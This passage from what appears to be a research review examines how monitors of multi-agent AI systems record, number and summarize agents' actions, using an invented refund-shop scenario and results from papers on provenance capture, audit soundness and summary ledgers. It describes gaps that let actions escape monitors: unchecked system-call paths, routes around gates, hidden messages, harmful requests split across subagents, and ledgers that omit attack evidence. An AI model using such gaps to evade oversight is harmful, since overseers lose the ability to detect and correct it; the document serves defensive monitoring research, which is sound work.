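The average is 25/36, or about 0.69. Adding the tool-call log raises it to 0.83, because that log contains the new version number and the amounts in A's command. A disk diff that keeps file contents would add the new settings and raise the average to 0.92. The contents of the temporary file would still be missing. Nian and colleagues point out that no later analysis can recover a detail if no entry recorded it and it left no trace elsewhere.

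The average also doesn't show which details are missing. The trace and the payment log lack several file contents, but only the amounts in `refunds.csv` explain why the shop overpaid by 315 euros. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that is absent from every relevant entry, nobody can tell from the record whether the agent obeyed the rule. Recording more file events without those amounts would not help the shop check whether the amounts in the list match the orders.

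Coverage is hard to measure in a real deployment, because the formula needs the full set of relevant actions and a monitor usually has only the recorded ones. The shop's six effects are known because the run is invented. A company could plant known actions in a test and count how many its monitor records. It could also compare two records, but that gives only an upper limit on coverage, since some actions may be missing from both.

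An action can also look harmless when the log omits the steps around it. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent sends an email after a policy check has blocked an earlier version and a person has approved the revision. If the log has only the final email, an auditor can't tell an ordinary message from an attempt to get around the check. Nian and colleagues therefore measure separately how many phases of a run, such as retries and approvals, appear in the record.

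### Making every action pass a recorder

A monitor can restrict how an agent can act instead of trying to find every action afterwards. *Complete mediation* is the principle that every access to a protected object must pass through the check that governs it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) attributes the principle to Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) and adds that mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act. For monitoring, every access must pass through a point that records it, even if that point cannot refuse it.

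A monitor's position determines what it can record. *Kairos* (2026), which presents a security system for agents, places its monitor where data enters and leaves the agent's isolated environment. A monitor that handles tool calls records only the actions an agent declares, so it would miss anything the shop's test script sent to another machine. A monitor at the boundary would also record that transfer, if data has no other way out of the environment.

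Agents can often achieve the same effect by several routes. *Metis* (2026) therefore recommends that a gate report which routes it controls. In *CONTINUITY* (2026), a test program caused a forbidden effect through a modelled route around the normal checks. Every permit and receipt on the normal route remained correct, so an auditor who inspected only the receipts would have found nothing wrong.

Developers can easily overlook such routes in their own systems. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an operating system that checks agents' tool use in its kernel. An earlier version of the paper claimed that all 123 paths went through the check. The author has since narrowed that claim to two interfaces and disclosed six system-call paths that still lack a check. Listing these six paths is more useful for monitoring than the original claim, because someone can watch or close them.

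### A completeness argument for one machine

Before agents became common, researchers had worked out how to argue that monitoring of a single computer is complete. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues, 2017) presented CamFlow, a recorder inside the Linux kernel that builds a provenance graph of files, processes and network packets. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (Pasquier, Han and colleagues, 2018) added CamQuery, which analyzes the graph while the machine is running.

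CamFlow records activity through the kernel's *security hooks*, points at which security software can allow or refuse access to an object such as a file. This makes it less likely to miss an access than a recorder that covers system calls one by one. For example, Linux programs can read a file with `read` or `pread64`, and a recorder that handled only `read` would miss reads made with `pread64`. CamFlow records the file access whichever call the program uses. Outgoing packets have no security hook, so CamFlow records them through the kernel's network filter.

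The argument for completeness has four steps:

1. Programs have to go through the kernel to reach files, other processes or the network.
2. Earlier researchers had formally verified that the security hooks are in the right places to control access to kernel objects.
3. Controlling access isn't quite the same as following information, and some flows could pass without triggering a hook. Other researchers analyzed the kernel's source code and showed that a small number of extra hooks would intercept them all.
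4. Each hook must also produce the right entry. The CamQuery team used a program to model what each hook records, then checked the models by hand.

In 2017 the CamFlow team acknowledged that the existing hooks might miss some flows and that nobody had formally shown CamFlow's record to be complete. The extra hooks strengthened the argument that the record is complete, but that argument is still specific to one version of the kernel, so the team repeats the analysis as the kernel and the recorder change. eBPF recorders need a separate argument, which depends on the hooks an administrator has chosen.

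The argument also assumes that the kernel is trustworthy, that an attacker has no physical access to the machine and that nobody can alter the stored record. Less obviously, it assumes that the machine is not restored to an earlier saved state. Pasquier and colleagues give the example of a rule that forbids anyone who has read Coca-Cola's recipe from reading Pepsi's. A user who read Coca-Cola's recipe and then restored the machine to an earlier state could read Pepsi's, and the record would show no violation. Several systems that undo agents' mistakes routinely restore saved states, so a monitor that works alongside them has to store its record separately from the state they restore.

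This kind of completeness makes the record less accurate. When two processes share memory, the kernel can't observe every exchange, so CamFlow records a possible flow between them whenever either one sends or receives something. This avoids missing real flows but, like Agent-Warden's rules, adds false links.

In CamFlow's tests, recording everything slowed compilation of the Linux kernel by 2% and a simulated email server by 11%. In a set of benchmarks for cloud software, the largest slowdown was 22%, on one database operation. Some individual system calls slowed much more, such as a request for a file's details, which took twice as long. In the CamQuery tests, the email workload took 14% longer with recording alone and 78% longer when the graph was also signed.

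Users can reduce the data by leaving out parts of the graph, but Pasquier and colleagues warn that the record is then no longer guaranteed to be complete. For a single web request, leaving out directories and permission checks reduced the data by 20%, from 12.45 to 9.98 KB. What users can safely omit depends on the question they want to answer. The shop needs every flow into `refunds.csv` to find out where the wrong figure came from, and every flow out of the key file to find out whether the private key leaked.

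The argument applies only within a single machine. CamFlow can match packets between two computers if both run it, but the payment service won't install the shop's recorder, so the shop would still need the service's log.

### Numbering entries so that omissions show

Even if every action passes a recorder, someone may later delete an entry. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose a way to make such deletions visible. Their design places recorders, which they call witnesses, outside the agents' control at five points: calls to the model, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory and delegations. Each channel has a counter, and every entry gets the next number. If someone removed B's timed-out request, the log of B's tool calls might look like this:

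```
40   refund 20 euros    confirmed
41   refund 350 euros   confirmed
43   refund 50 euros    confirmed
```

Because number 42 is missing, the monitor can tell that B made another call, but not what the call was. The witness numbers each call as it passes, so an omitted entry leaves a gap. A hash chain alone would not reveal a call that the harness never wrote down. The monitor can see a gap only after the next entry arrives. If someone deletes the last few entries, the log appears to end earlier, and the monitor needs a final count to detect the deletion.

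The numbers protect only channels that have a witness. The tool-call witness would number the `make test` call but not the script's change to the settings file or its reading of the key, so the log would omit both without showing a gap. For this reason, Sardianos and colleagues describe their guarantee as relative to the channel. They require the company to sign and publish, before the agents start work, a list of the channels it records and those it knows it does not record. An investigator could then tell evidence that the company never planned to collect from evidence that has gone missing.

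Anyone who controls a witness could also make it skip an action without using up a number. To guard against this, the design keeps the witness's signing keys in protected hardware and checks the witness's records against those of other organizations for contradictions. HANSARD is a proposal, not a working system, and it leaves open whether the overhead of recording at all five points would be acceptable at normal workloads.

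### Why one violation can settle a claim

Zhao considers what an auditor can conclude from incomplete records. In an invented case, a firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. To make this claim checkable, Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments sent in March and to one version of the firm's policy. The policy requires a *grant*, a permission from the firm's authorization server that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A person must approve the grant before the email goes out.

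The agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway each keep a log. The evidence leads to different conclusions about different emails:

| Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The agent's settings include an approval step | Undecidable, because settings don't show what the agent sent |
| The server recorded an approval, and the gateway delivered the matching email four seconds later | This email followed the policy |
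| The agent's chat interface logged a confirmation, but the server's complete log has no grant | This email broke the policy, so the claim is false |
| The agent's entry names no grant, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable for this email |

The fourth email, which only the gateway logged, is also undecidable because its sender is unknown. A lost log is a record-keeping fault, but it doesn't prove that the agent broke the policy.

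Zhao's general results assume a simple model. The agent and the team that runs it may leave actions out of their own records but never invent any. Independent writers accurately record what passes through them, and the agent's team can't change those records. A *world* is one possible history of the period, including its records. A decision rule is *sound* if it never classifies a false claim as supported or a true one as contradicted.

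Let $R(w)$ be the records that the rule reads in world $w$. The central lemma is that if

$$R(w_1) = R(w_2)$$

and the claim is true in $w_1$ but false in $w_2$, a sound rule must answer "undecidable" in both. The rule has the same records in both worlds, so it must give the same answer. "Supported" would be wrong in $w_2$, and "contradicted" would be wrong in $w_1$.

Three corollaries follow by constructing a suitable second world:

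- **Coverage.** Suppose the agent could always have sent one more forbidden email without changing any independent record. A world with that email has the same records as one without it, so the auditor can never declare the claim supported.
- **Authorization.** Suppose only the agent's own interface records approvals. The records would be the same if nobody had approved an email, so they can't support a claim that somebody did.
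- **Integrity.** Signatures and hash chains don't help, because an email the agent never logged changes neither. The tests of sealed logs had the same outcome in practice.

Disproving the claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. If the records establish that even one email within the policy's scope was sent, and a complete log of grants contains no grant for it, the claim must be false. Supporting the claim requires evidence that would have revealed any violation, including one the agent left out of its log.

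The shop could use this distinction when deciding what to promise its customers. The 350-euro refund alone disproves the claim that every refund matches an order. To support that claim for a whole month, the shop would need the payment service's complete list of refunds and good reason to believe the agents can't pay by any other route. The claim that no agent or script read a private key all month would be harder to support, because it would require a recorder on every route to the key, with no interruptions and no lost events.

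The results follow almost directly from the definitions, but they are useful because they rule out a common argument for tamper-proof logs. They assume, optimistically, that the agent's records contain no invented actions. Dropping this assumption would mainly make violations harder to establish, and it wouldn't make compliance easier to prove.

The requirement for certainty is a more important limit. A sound rule must never be wrong, whereas human auditors often examine a sample and accept a small risk of error. Zhao doesn't cover sampling. A company may reasonably rely on evidence that violations are very rare, as long as it doesn't present this as proof that there were none. Zhao also hasn't tested the method on real records.

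### What stays out of reach

Recording can't guarantee that every action went through a recorded channel. *Governed MCP*, for instance, doesn't cover attacks on the kernel, hardware tampering or leaks through the timing of events. Agents could also hide information in ordinary messages, and a monitor might not recognize it even with a complete message log. Isolation leaves agents fewer ways to bypass the recorded channels, but someone still has to verify that the isolation works.

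A more ordinary obstacle is that some effects happen on machines other parties control. If the test script had sent the private key to an unknown server, the shop could record the connection but not what the server's owner did next. In larger deployments, the model provider, the toolmaker and the customer may each hold part of the record. According to Nian and colleagues, it is an open problem how such parties could reach a joint verdict without one of them holding the whole record.

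Records also contain little evidence of what a reader did with information. A trace can show that the script opened the key file, and perhaps that it later contacted another machine, but these events alone don't establish that the key affected what the script sent. If a person reads a secret on a screen and uses it weeks later, the machine's record may contain nothing that links the two events.

Intent is even harder to establish. In Zhao's email case, the interface recorded a confirmation under an employee's account, but this doesn't show that the employee opened the attachment or understood what would happen. An agent's purpose is just as hard to infer from its system calls. Some rules depend on meaning, such as a ban on revealing anything that could identify a customer. Nian and colleagues limit their measures to rules that a program can check and leave rules like this for future research.

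### Cost and privacy

Recording an extra channel can reveal more actions, but someone has to store, process and review the data. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) considers a bank whose agents check new customers' identities and credit histories. It argues that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive, but gives no estimate. The bank would also need reviewers who can tell a defensible decision from a discriminatory one.

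The delay that monitoring adds to each action is a smaller concern. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a tool some of them developed, checks and records a tool call in a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. This figure does not cover monitoring everything a command does after the tool call.

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring high-risk agents more closely and recording less about the rest. They cite network security, where companies may log only one packet in a thousand. Sampling works well for measuring traffic but is poorly suited to catching one disastrous action. A monitor that records a random one in a thousand payments has a 99.9% chance of missing a single wrong refund.

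It is safer to record consequential actions in full and save money on the analysis. Anthropic did something similar with its classifiers, which check model outputs for forbidden content. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, it reduced their extra computing cost from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and reserving the expensive check for suspicious cases. The light check can still miss something, but a full record lets someone return to the case later.

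Companies are also extending monitoring to work that never reaches customers. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it now monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which its most advanced models learn from rewards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

Privacy can be a reason to leave out details even when storage is cheap. A high-fidelity record of the bank's agents would contain a second copy of its customers' financial data, and anyone who broke into the monitor could read it. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records can conflict with data-protection rules against collecting more data than necessary. They mention redaction and selective recording as possible remedies, but haven't shown which preserve enough detail for an audit.

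Zhao suggests that the independent record keep only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention. For the shop's refunds, those fields could be the order number, the amount, the time and the payment service's identifier. The monitor wouldn't need the customer's name or bank details. For the private key, it would need the file's path and the process that opened it, but not the key itself.

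Sardianos and colleagues would also keep hashes of log entries for years but delete the contents sooner. A hash can confirm that a surviving copy of an entry is unchanged, but it can't replace a lost one. The shop would therefore have to keep the actual refund amounts for as long as a customer could dispute a payment.

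## What is lost when shared state is summarized for a monitor

A person or a model still has to read the shop's record, however complete it is. Full records are often too long to reread for every new question, so monitors often work from shortened versions. A *summary ledger* is a short factual account of a run, written for a monitor to read in place of the full record. Its writer knows only what the full record contains, so the ledger isn't an independent record, and checks that rely on it can't consider anything the writer left out.

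### Why and how records get shorter

The most obvious reason to summarize is length. The 3,973 coding-agent runs collected in *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) had raw logs averaging 35,664 lines. A monitor that checks eight rules separately may have to read each log eight times, which adds to the cost.

A monitor can also perform worse when the record it reads is long. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes "context rot", a sharp fall in a model's performance as its input grows. The effect varies between models. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven monitor models that were nearly perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, and their results on short sessions did not predict the drop.

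The table shows five ways to shorten a record and what each might produce for the shop's refund list:

| Method | Possible entry for the refund list |
|---|---|
| Selection by a script | `refunds.csv`, 20, 350, 50 |
| Prose summary | "Subagent A saved a list of three refunds, and subagent B paid them." |
| Ledger with fixed fields | Action: create file. Target: `refunds.csv`. Result: success. |
| Graph | A node for A's command, linked through the file to a node for B's payments |
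| Pointer | The location of a stored copy of `refunds.csv`, version 1 |

Developers can combine these methods. Anthropic, for example, has used layers of prose summaries to monitor agents that operate a computer. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe this as promising early research in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. Jyu and colleagues' tool turns a log into a graph with an average of 34.5 nodes, and clicking a node opens the original step. Five people answered questions such as which run repeated a command at least 20 times. They got 21 of 25 answers right with the graph and 2 of 25 with a text viewer. The graph probably helps less than this suggests, because everyone used it after the text viewer and the questions suited a visual search.

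### What a summary can add

Information theory sets a limit on every one of these methods. Let $X$ be the full record, $Y$ the correct verdict on some rule, and $S$ a summary made only from $X$. The *mutual information* $I(X;Y)$ measures how much reading the record reduces uncertainty about the verdict. The *data-processing inequality* is

$$I(S;Y) \leq I(X;Y).$$

A summary made only from the record can't contain more information about the verdict than the record does, no matter how good the model that rewords, sorts or compresses the record.

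Suppose half of the shop's stored runs contain a wrong refund amount. Before the monitor reads anything about a run, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether that run contains an error ($Y$). A record ($X$) that includes the refunds and the orders removes all of that uncertainty, so $I(X;Y)$ is 1 bit. The summary ($S$) "Refund list updated, three rows" would be the same for good and bad runs, so $I(S;Y)$ is 0.

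The inequality assumes a reader with unlimited ability, and real monitors have limits. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore measure only the information that a particular kind of reader can use. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of prediction methods available to the reader. A method $f$ turns a text $x$ into a probability $f[x](y)$ for each verdict $y$. The uncertainty that remains after reading is the average surprise under the best available method,

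$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[X](Y)\right],$$

and the usable information is the reduction from the uncertainty without any text:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

Processing can increase this quantity. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which in principle contains everything in the plain text but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that processing creates no new information and only makes the existing information easier to use. A small model that loses track of the amounts in a long log and guesses gets 0 bits from it, while the line "refund of 350 euros, order for 35" would give it the whole bit.

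Tests on failed multi-agent runs show the same effect. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the step at which each run first went wrong. Grouping consecutive steps by the same agent, without changing their text, raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 20.6% to 48.4%. The newer Opus 5 improved only from 46.4% to 48.8%, probably because it could already follow the structure in the raw log. The benefit of a shortened record therefore depends on the model used as the monitor, and a stronger model may gain little while still losing whatever the summary omits.

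### What "three rows" leaves out

"Refund list updated, three rows" is true of `refunds.csv`, but it drops the amounts, the author, any earlier version and the order of events. Most of the rules that the shop might want to check depend on one of these:

| Rule | Detail needed | Can the monitor check it from the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| The list has no more than ten refunds | Number of rows | Yes |
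| Every amount equals the order record | Amounts | No |
| Only A may write the list | Author | No |
| Nobody may alter an amount already in the list | Earlier version | No |
| Nobody may change the list after B reads it | Order of writes and reads | No |

The word "updated" is ambiguous too. In the shop's run, A created the file, but the summary would also fit a run in which A overwrote an earlier, correct amount. By Zhao's lemma, a monitor that sees only the summary therefore cannot decide whether the run broke the rule against altering amounts.

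A slightly longer sentence would be much more informative: "A created `refunds.csv` with refunds of 20, 350 and 50 euros, and B then read it." The monitor could check these amounts against the order records. The sentence also shows that A wrote the file before B read it. The first summary is only a few words shorter but describes the same effect much less faithfully, mainly because of which details the writer left out.

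### Testing ledgers on 900 stored runs

*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar et al., 2026) tested whether ledgers work for rules that nobody had thought of when a run was stored. A writer model reads the run once, without seeing any rule, and records facts in a ledger without judging them. Later, a reader model receives the ledger and one rule, but not the original run, and returns a verdict and a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The writer and the main reader were both Gemma 4 12B, a small model.

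The researchers compared two kinds of ledger. The *narrative ledger* is a chronological prose account of every action, with a target length of about 1,100 tokens. The *structured ledger* has seven fixed sections, including the user's constraints, the state of the environment and the actions that changed something.

The 900 runs came in equal numbers from three benchmarks. SHADE-Arena contains office tasks, and in half of its runs the agent also completed a hidden harmful task. τ-bench covers customer service for airlines and shops, and the τ²-bench runs cover telephone support. The rules fell into three groups. Single-action rules forbid one thing, such as completing a purchase. Reworded rules forbid the same things without naming the tools. Combined rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone the user never mentioned, depend on several facts. Scripts worked out the correct verdicts from the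 tool results.

The scores are AUCs (areas under the curve), the measure King and colleagues used for their detectors. Here an AUC is the chance that a run that broke the rule gets a higher suspicion score than one that obeyed it:

| Rules | Narrative ledger, 12B reader | Full text, 12B reader | Full text, 31B reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, single-action | .882 | .881 | .923 |
| SHADE-Arena, reworded | .891 | .836 | .898 |
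| SHADE-Arena, combined | .777 | .706 | .713 |
| τ-bench, single-action | .938 | .830 | .929 |
| τ-bench, reworded | .920 | .769 | .829 |
| τ-bench, combined | .825 | .823 | .905 |
| τ²-bench, single-action | .979 | .971 | .992 |
| τ²-bench, reworded | .966 | .816 | .969 |

With the same 12B reader, the ledger was significantly better on four of the eight sets: the combined rules on SHADE-Arena, both τ-bench sets without combined rules, and the reworded rules on τ²-bench. The other four showed no significant difference. Rewording a rule worsened the 12B reader's performance on the full text but barely affected its performance on the ledger.

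The ledger's lead on SHADE-Arena's combined rules came mostly from the rule about recipients the user hadn't mentioned, on which the ledger scored .840 and the full text .591. On the other three rules, their scores were equal or close. The practical difference was still large. With thresholds meant to keep false alarms to at most 10%, the ledger reader caught 60% of violations of the combined rules, while the 12B reader of the full text caught 6% and the 31B reader caught 45%.

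The full text did contain the evidence. When the researchers made the 12B reader list the relevant actions before giving its verdict, it scored .772 on the combined rules, compared with .780 for the ledger, excluding answers that ran out of space. But the reader has to repeat this work for every rule, using about 30,000 tokens each time on SHADE-Arena, whereas a check against the ledger uses about 2,100.

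Writing the ledger costs about 31,900 tokens per run, so it pays off once the number of rules $k$ exceeds

$$\frac{31.9}{30.1 - 2.1} \approx 1.1,$$

with costs in thousands of tokens. A single check is cheaper on the full text, and from the second onwards the ledger is cheaper. For eight rules it takes 48,800 tokens instead of 240,400, or about one fifth. The saving is smaller on shorter runs, and it depends on rules arriving one at a time. In a separate test with ten rules in a single request, rereading the full text cost about the same as using a structured ledger and was about as accurate.

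### Which details survived

Nagarajan and colleagues checked 611 successful actions that had a recipient, an amount or a file. The narrative ledgers kept that detail with its action in 71% of cases, compared with only 30% for the structured ledgers. One structured ledger merged ten purchases into a single line and lost the amount needed to apply a spending rule. Training the writer on examples from a stronger model raised the structured ledgers' rate to 57%. Fixed fields therefore don't guarantee that the writer records enough detail.

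Giving the reader more text didn't help either. Adding the full action log after the narrative ledger lowered the score on SHADE-Arena's combined rules from .777 to .691. Putting the log first gave a score of .740, still no better than the ledger alone.

A script may be enough for simple rules. One that listed each tool call with its addresses, amounts and other identifiers scored .963 on τ-bench's single-action rules, above the narrative ledger's .938. The script had an advantage because it could read tool calls that the models' text omitted for half of the runs. It scored .496 on τ-bench's combined rules, about the same as guessing, because its list didn't include the user's messages.

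### Where the ledgers failed

The largest losses came on 159 runs in which agents operated a computer and might have carried out a hidden attack:

| What the 12B reader received | AUC | Tokens per check |
|---|---|---|
| Full run | .896 | 16,800 |
| Full action log | .865 | 15,000 |
| Narrative ledger | .770 | 2,100 |
| Structured ledger | .743 | 1,500 |
| Structured ledger with state-changing actions | .855 | 14,900 |

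Adding the original entries for actions that changed something closed about three quarters of the gap between the structured ledger and the full run. It also undid most of the reduction in length, because the evidence was in file contents and command outputs, which made up most of the log.

The 12B reader caught some attacks in the full run but missed them in the structured ledger. In eight of 20 such cases examined, the ledger left out the evidence, such as a command shortcut that copied documents to a hidden folder. In six, the ledger included the evidence but the reader overlooked it, even when a changed salary was recorded word for word. The other six were unclear or had different causes. A better ledger writer would therefore fix only some of the misses.

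Ledgers also did badly on rules about what a message contained. Two such rules prohibited sending someone's private information to others and carrying out transactions or data sharing that the user hadn't requested. On these rules, the narrative ledger scored .559 and the full text .685. An entry such as "A emailed the supplier" leaves out the contents of the email, which a monitor needs to detect the violation.

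The failure most relevant to hierarchies was that the narrative ledgers often omitted who had acted. In the telephone support runs, the customer could also change settings, and in roughly 237 of 300 runs the ledger recorded a customer's action without attributing it to the customer. One rule forbade the agent to switch on roaming. In 14 runs where the agent obeyed this rule, the ledger mentioned the customer's own roaming change without attribution, and the reader wrongly flagged 12 of them. It flagged none of the other 247 runs where the agent obeyed the rule. If the agent and the customer were instead two subagents, the same omission would lead a monitor to blame the wrong one.

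### No direct test on shared state

These ledgers described the stored runs of single agents. No published experiment seems to have measured what a monitor loses when it reads a summary of the files, memory and databases that a hierarchy of agents shares. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) includes tasks with a persistent workspace, but it tests whether an agent can finish its work after its context has been shortened, not whether a monitor can judge that work.

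The closest evidence comes from an experiment that removed records instead of summarizing them. In *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, Han (2026) gave a small team of agents a set of reports to combine into a decision. Han broke one part of the process at a time: the delivery of information, the rules for accepting evidence, the upkeep of shared state, or the final action. A model identified the broken part in 76 of 288 runs (26%) from the agents' messages and the final action. It identified 182 (63%) with the internal records, which included versions of the shared state. It still missed most of the faults in shared state, so access to those records is not always enough.

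Han also proves that removing records should never reverse a verdict. Let $W(E)$ be the set of possible runs that fit the records $E$. A violation is "supported" if every run in the set breaks the rule, "ruled out" if none does, and "unknown" otherwise. If $E'$ is what remains after some records are removed, then

$$W(E) \subseteq W(E').$$

If every run in the larger set breaks the rule, so does every run in the smaller one. Removing information can therefore turn a definite verdict into "unknown" but not into its opposite.

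Models don't reliably withhold a verdict when the decisive records are missing. With a general prompt, the model gave a definite verdict in 576 of 768 cases from which Han had removed those records. With a prompt that specified which records each verdict required, it did so in 53 of 533 completed answers. The second prompt helped less on a system built by other developers, where removing irrelevant records changed the verdict in 15 of 28 cases, compared with none of 287 in Han's own benchmark.

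A summary can do more damage than a deletion because it rewords the records. If the writer turned A's entry of 350 euros into "A corrected the refund list", a reader could conclude that the amount was right. Han's guarantee doesn't cover summaries, since it applies only if the remaining records stay unchanged.

Thinner records also seem to obscure where a fault began more than whether one occurred. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested five models on a simulated workflow in which a component chose the wrong record early on and a later step updated that record. With the full trace, the models identified the step where the error began in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases. With only metadata, or only the fields that map onto two common logging standards, none exceeded 0.5%, yet their scores for detecting that something had gone wrong stayed between 99.5% and 100%. Likewise, a summary of the shop's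 run that kept only the totals would show that the shop had overpaid, but not that A had entered the wrong amount. The loss may be smaller in real failed runs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) found that logs containing only agents' outputs were too thin for reliable attribution in at least 21% of 184 failures.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that an orchestrator can divide a harmful request so that the harm shows only when all the subagents' records are read together. Tests on single agents can't reveal this problem. Summarizing each subagent separately could remove the details that connect the records. For example, "A prepared the refund list" and "B paid the listed refunds" both look harmless, and a monitor can't link them without the file version and the amounts. In a run like the one Transect mapped, a summary could remove many such links.

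### Keeping a path to the original

Agent developers have a related problem, because an agent on a long task has to shorten its own history. Their solutions deal with what agents read, but some could also be used for monitors.

Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Trajectory Compression*, decide separately for each field in the history how much of it to show the agent:

- **Exact:** the original value
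- **Summary:** a short description
- **Pointer:** a reference to the stored original
- **Drop:** nothing

The system works backwards from the agent's unfinished tasks to find the fields they depend on. If one task needs a summary and another needs a pointer, and neither form is enough for both, it keeps the exact value. It also keeps exact values when a dependency is unclear. The original values stay in storage, even for fields the system drops. On two benchmarks, the system cost 19.7% and 29.1% less to run than the strongest alternatives.

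A monitor could use the same four levels, but it couldn't choose between them in the same way. The agent can tell from its unfinished tasks what it will need next, whereas the shop may not know next year's rules. *Librarian Agents* (Singh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this uncertainty in collections of documents. A builder agent writes summaries before anyone has asked a question, and each summary links to its sources. Because no summary can anticipate every question, the builder can delete its own summaries but not the original documents. Singh and colleagues call this "faithful fallback".

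Because a file path leads only to the current contents, a monitor's pointer should identify a stored version and include its hash.

Summaries of summaries carry an extra risk. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, studied agents that repeatedly merged new events into an old summary. They measured how much an agent's choice of next action differed from the choice it would make with its full history, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was 0.149 when the newest events stayed in their original form, 0.233 when the agent had merged them into the summary, and 0.289 when they were missing. Agents also repeated more actions after merging. A monitor doesn't act, so these numbers don't apply to it directly, but they are a reason to write each ledger from the original record and to keep events in order.

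In Bakish and colleagues' method, a reader starts from a graph, opens log entries when it needs them, and blames an earlier step only if the log confirms the link. The reader found the right step in 55.2% of runs, compared with 50.4% when a model received the same graph and the log in a single prompt. On a second set of failures it found the right step only 29.3% of the time, so the method is far from reliable. It also looks for the origin of a known failure, whereas a monitor first has to notice that something is wrong.

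### Designing a ledger for the shop

The agents shouldn't summarize their own work, since A doesn't know about the settings file and either agent could leave out a mistake. A separate model is a better choice, but by the data-processing inequality, it can't recover information missing from its inputs. The tool-call log alone doesn't show the rewritten settings or the private key, so the model also needs the file changes, the system-call record and the payment service's log. Nagarajan and colleagues didn't test agents that try to mislead the summarizer, so the shop shouldn't assume that a ledger would expose one. A script is safer than a model for fields that a program can copy, such as amounts and times.

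**Whether the rule is known in advance.** The shop already knows that refunds must match orders, so a program can check this on the original data before anyone writes a summary, and store the result with its evidence. The ledger is for rules that come later, so its writer has to keep details that have no obvious use yet. *Slipstream* (2026) similarly warns that information in an agent's history that looks incidental may become necessary.

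**Which fields stay exact.** The failures above suggest keeping the agent, the action, the object and its version, the amount or recipient, the result, and the order of events. The user's request should be there too, because many rules depend on it. For the refunds, the ledger could look like this:

```
no.  agent  action   object                   exact details           original
31   A      create   refunds.csv, version 1   20, 350 and 50 euros    command 31
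32   B      read     refunds.csv, version 1   -                       command 32
33   B      refund   first customer           20 euros, confirmed     request 1
34   B      refund   second customer          350 euros, confirmed    request 2
35   B      refund   third customer           50 euros, no reply      request 3
36   B      refund   third customer           50 euros, confirmed     request 4
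```

The monitor can check every rule in the earlier table with these six lines if it also has the order records and the ledger includes every write to the file. Lines 35 and 36 must stay separate, because merging them into "50-euro refund completed" would hide the possible duplicate. A list of 3,000 refunds wouldn't fit, so the ledger would need a pointer to the stored list, along with the total and the result of the program's check. Emails and long command outputs would also need pointers, because the monitor can't judge their contents from a description.

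The monitor should go back to the full text when the ledger lacks a detail that the rule requires, when the rule concerns message contents or long outputs, when the ledger writer fails, and before anyone acts on a serious accusation. In the computer-use tests, one trained writer got stuck and produced no ledger for 9.4% of runs. Reading the full text of those runs raised the score from .788 to .844, at an average of 4,400 tokens per check.

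Returning occasionally is affordable. If one check in ten on a SHADE-Arena run also required the full text, eight rules would cost about

$$31.9 + 8 \times (2.1 + 0.1 \times 30.1) \approx 73$$

thousand tokens, still less than a third of the cost of rereading every time. The monitor should spend some of this on a random sample of runs that look clean, because a ledger that omits a violation may give the reader no reason to look further. The shop also has to keep the originals for as long as it may want to apply new rules.
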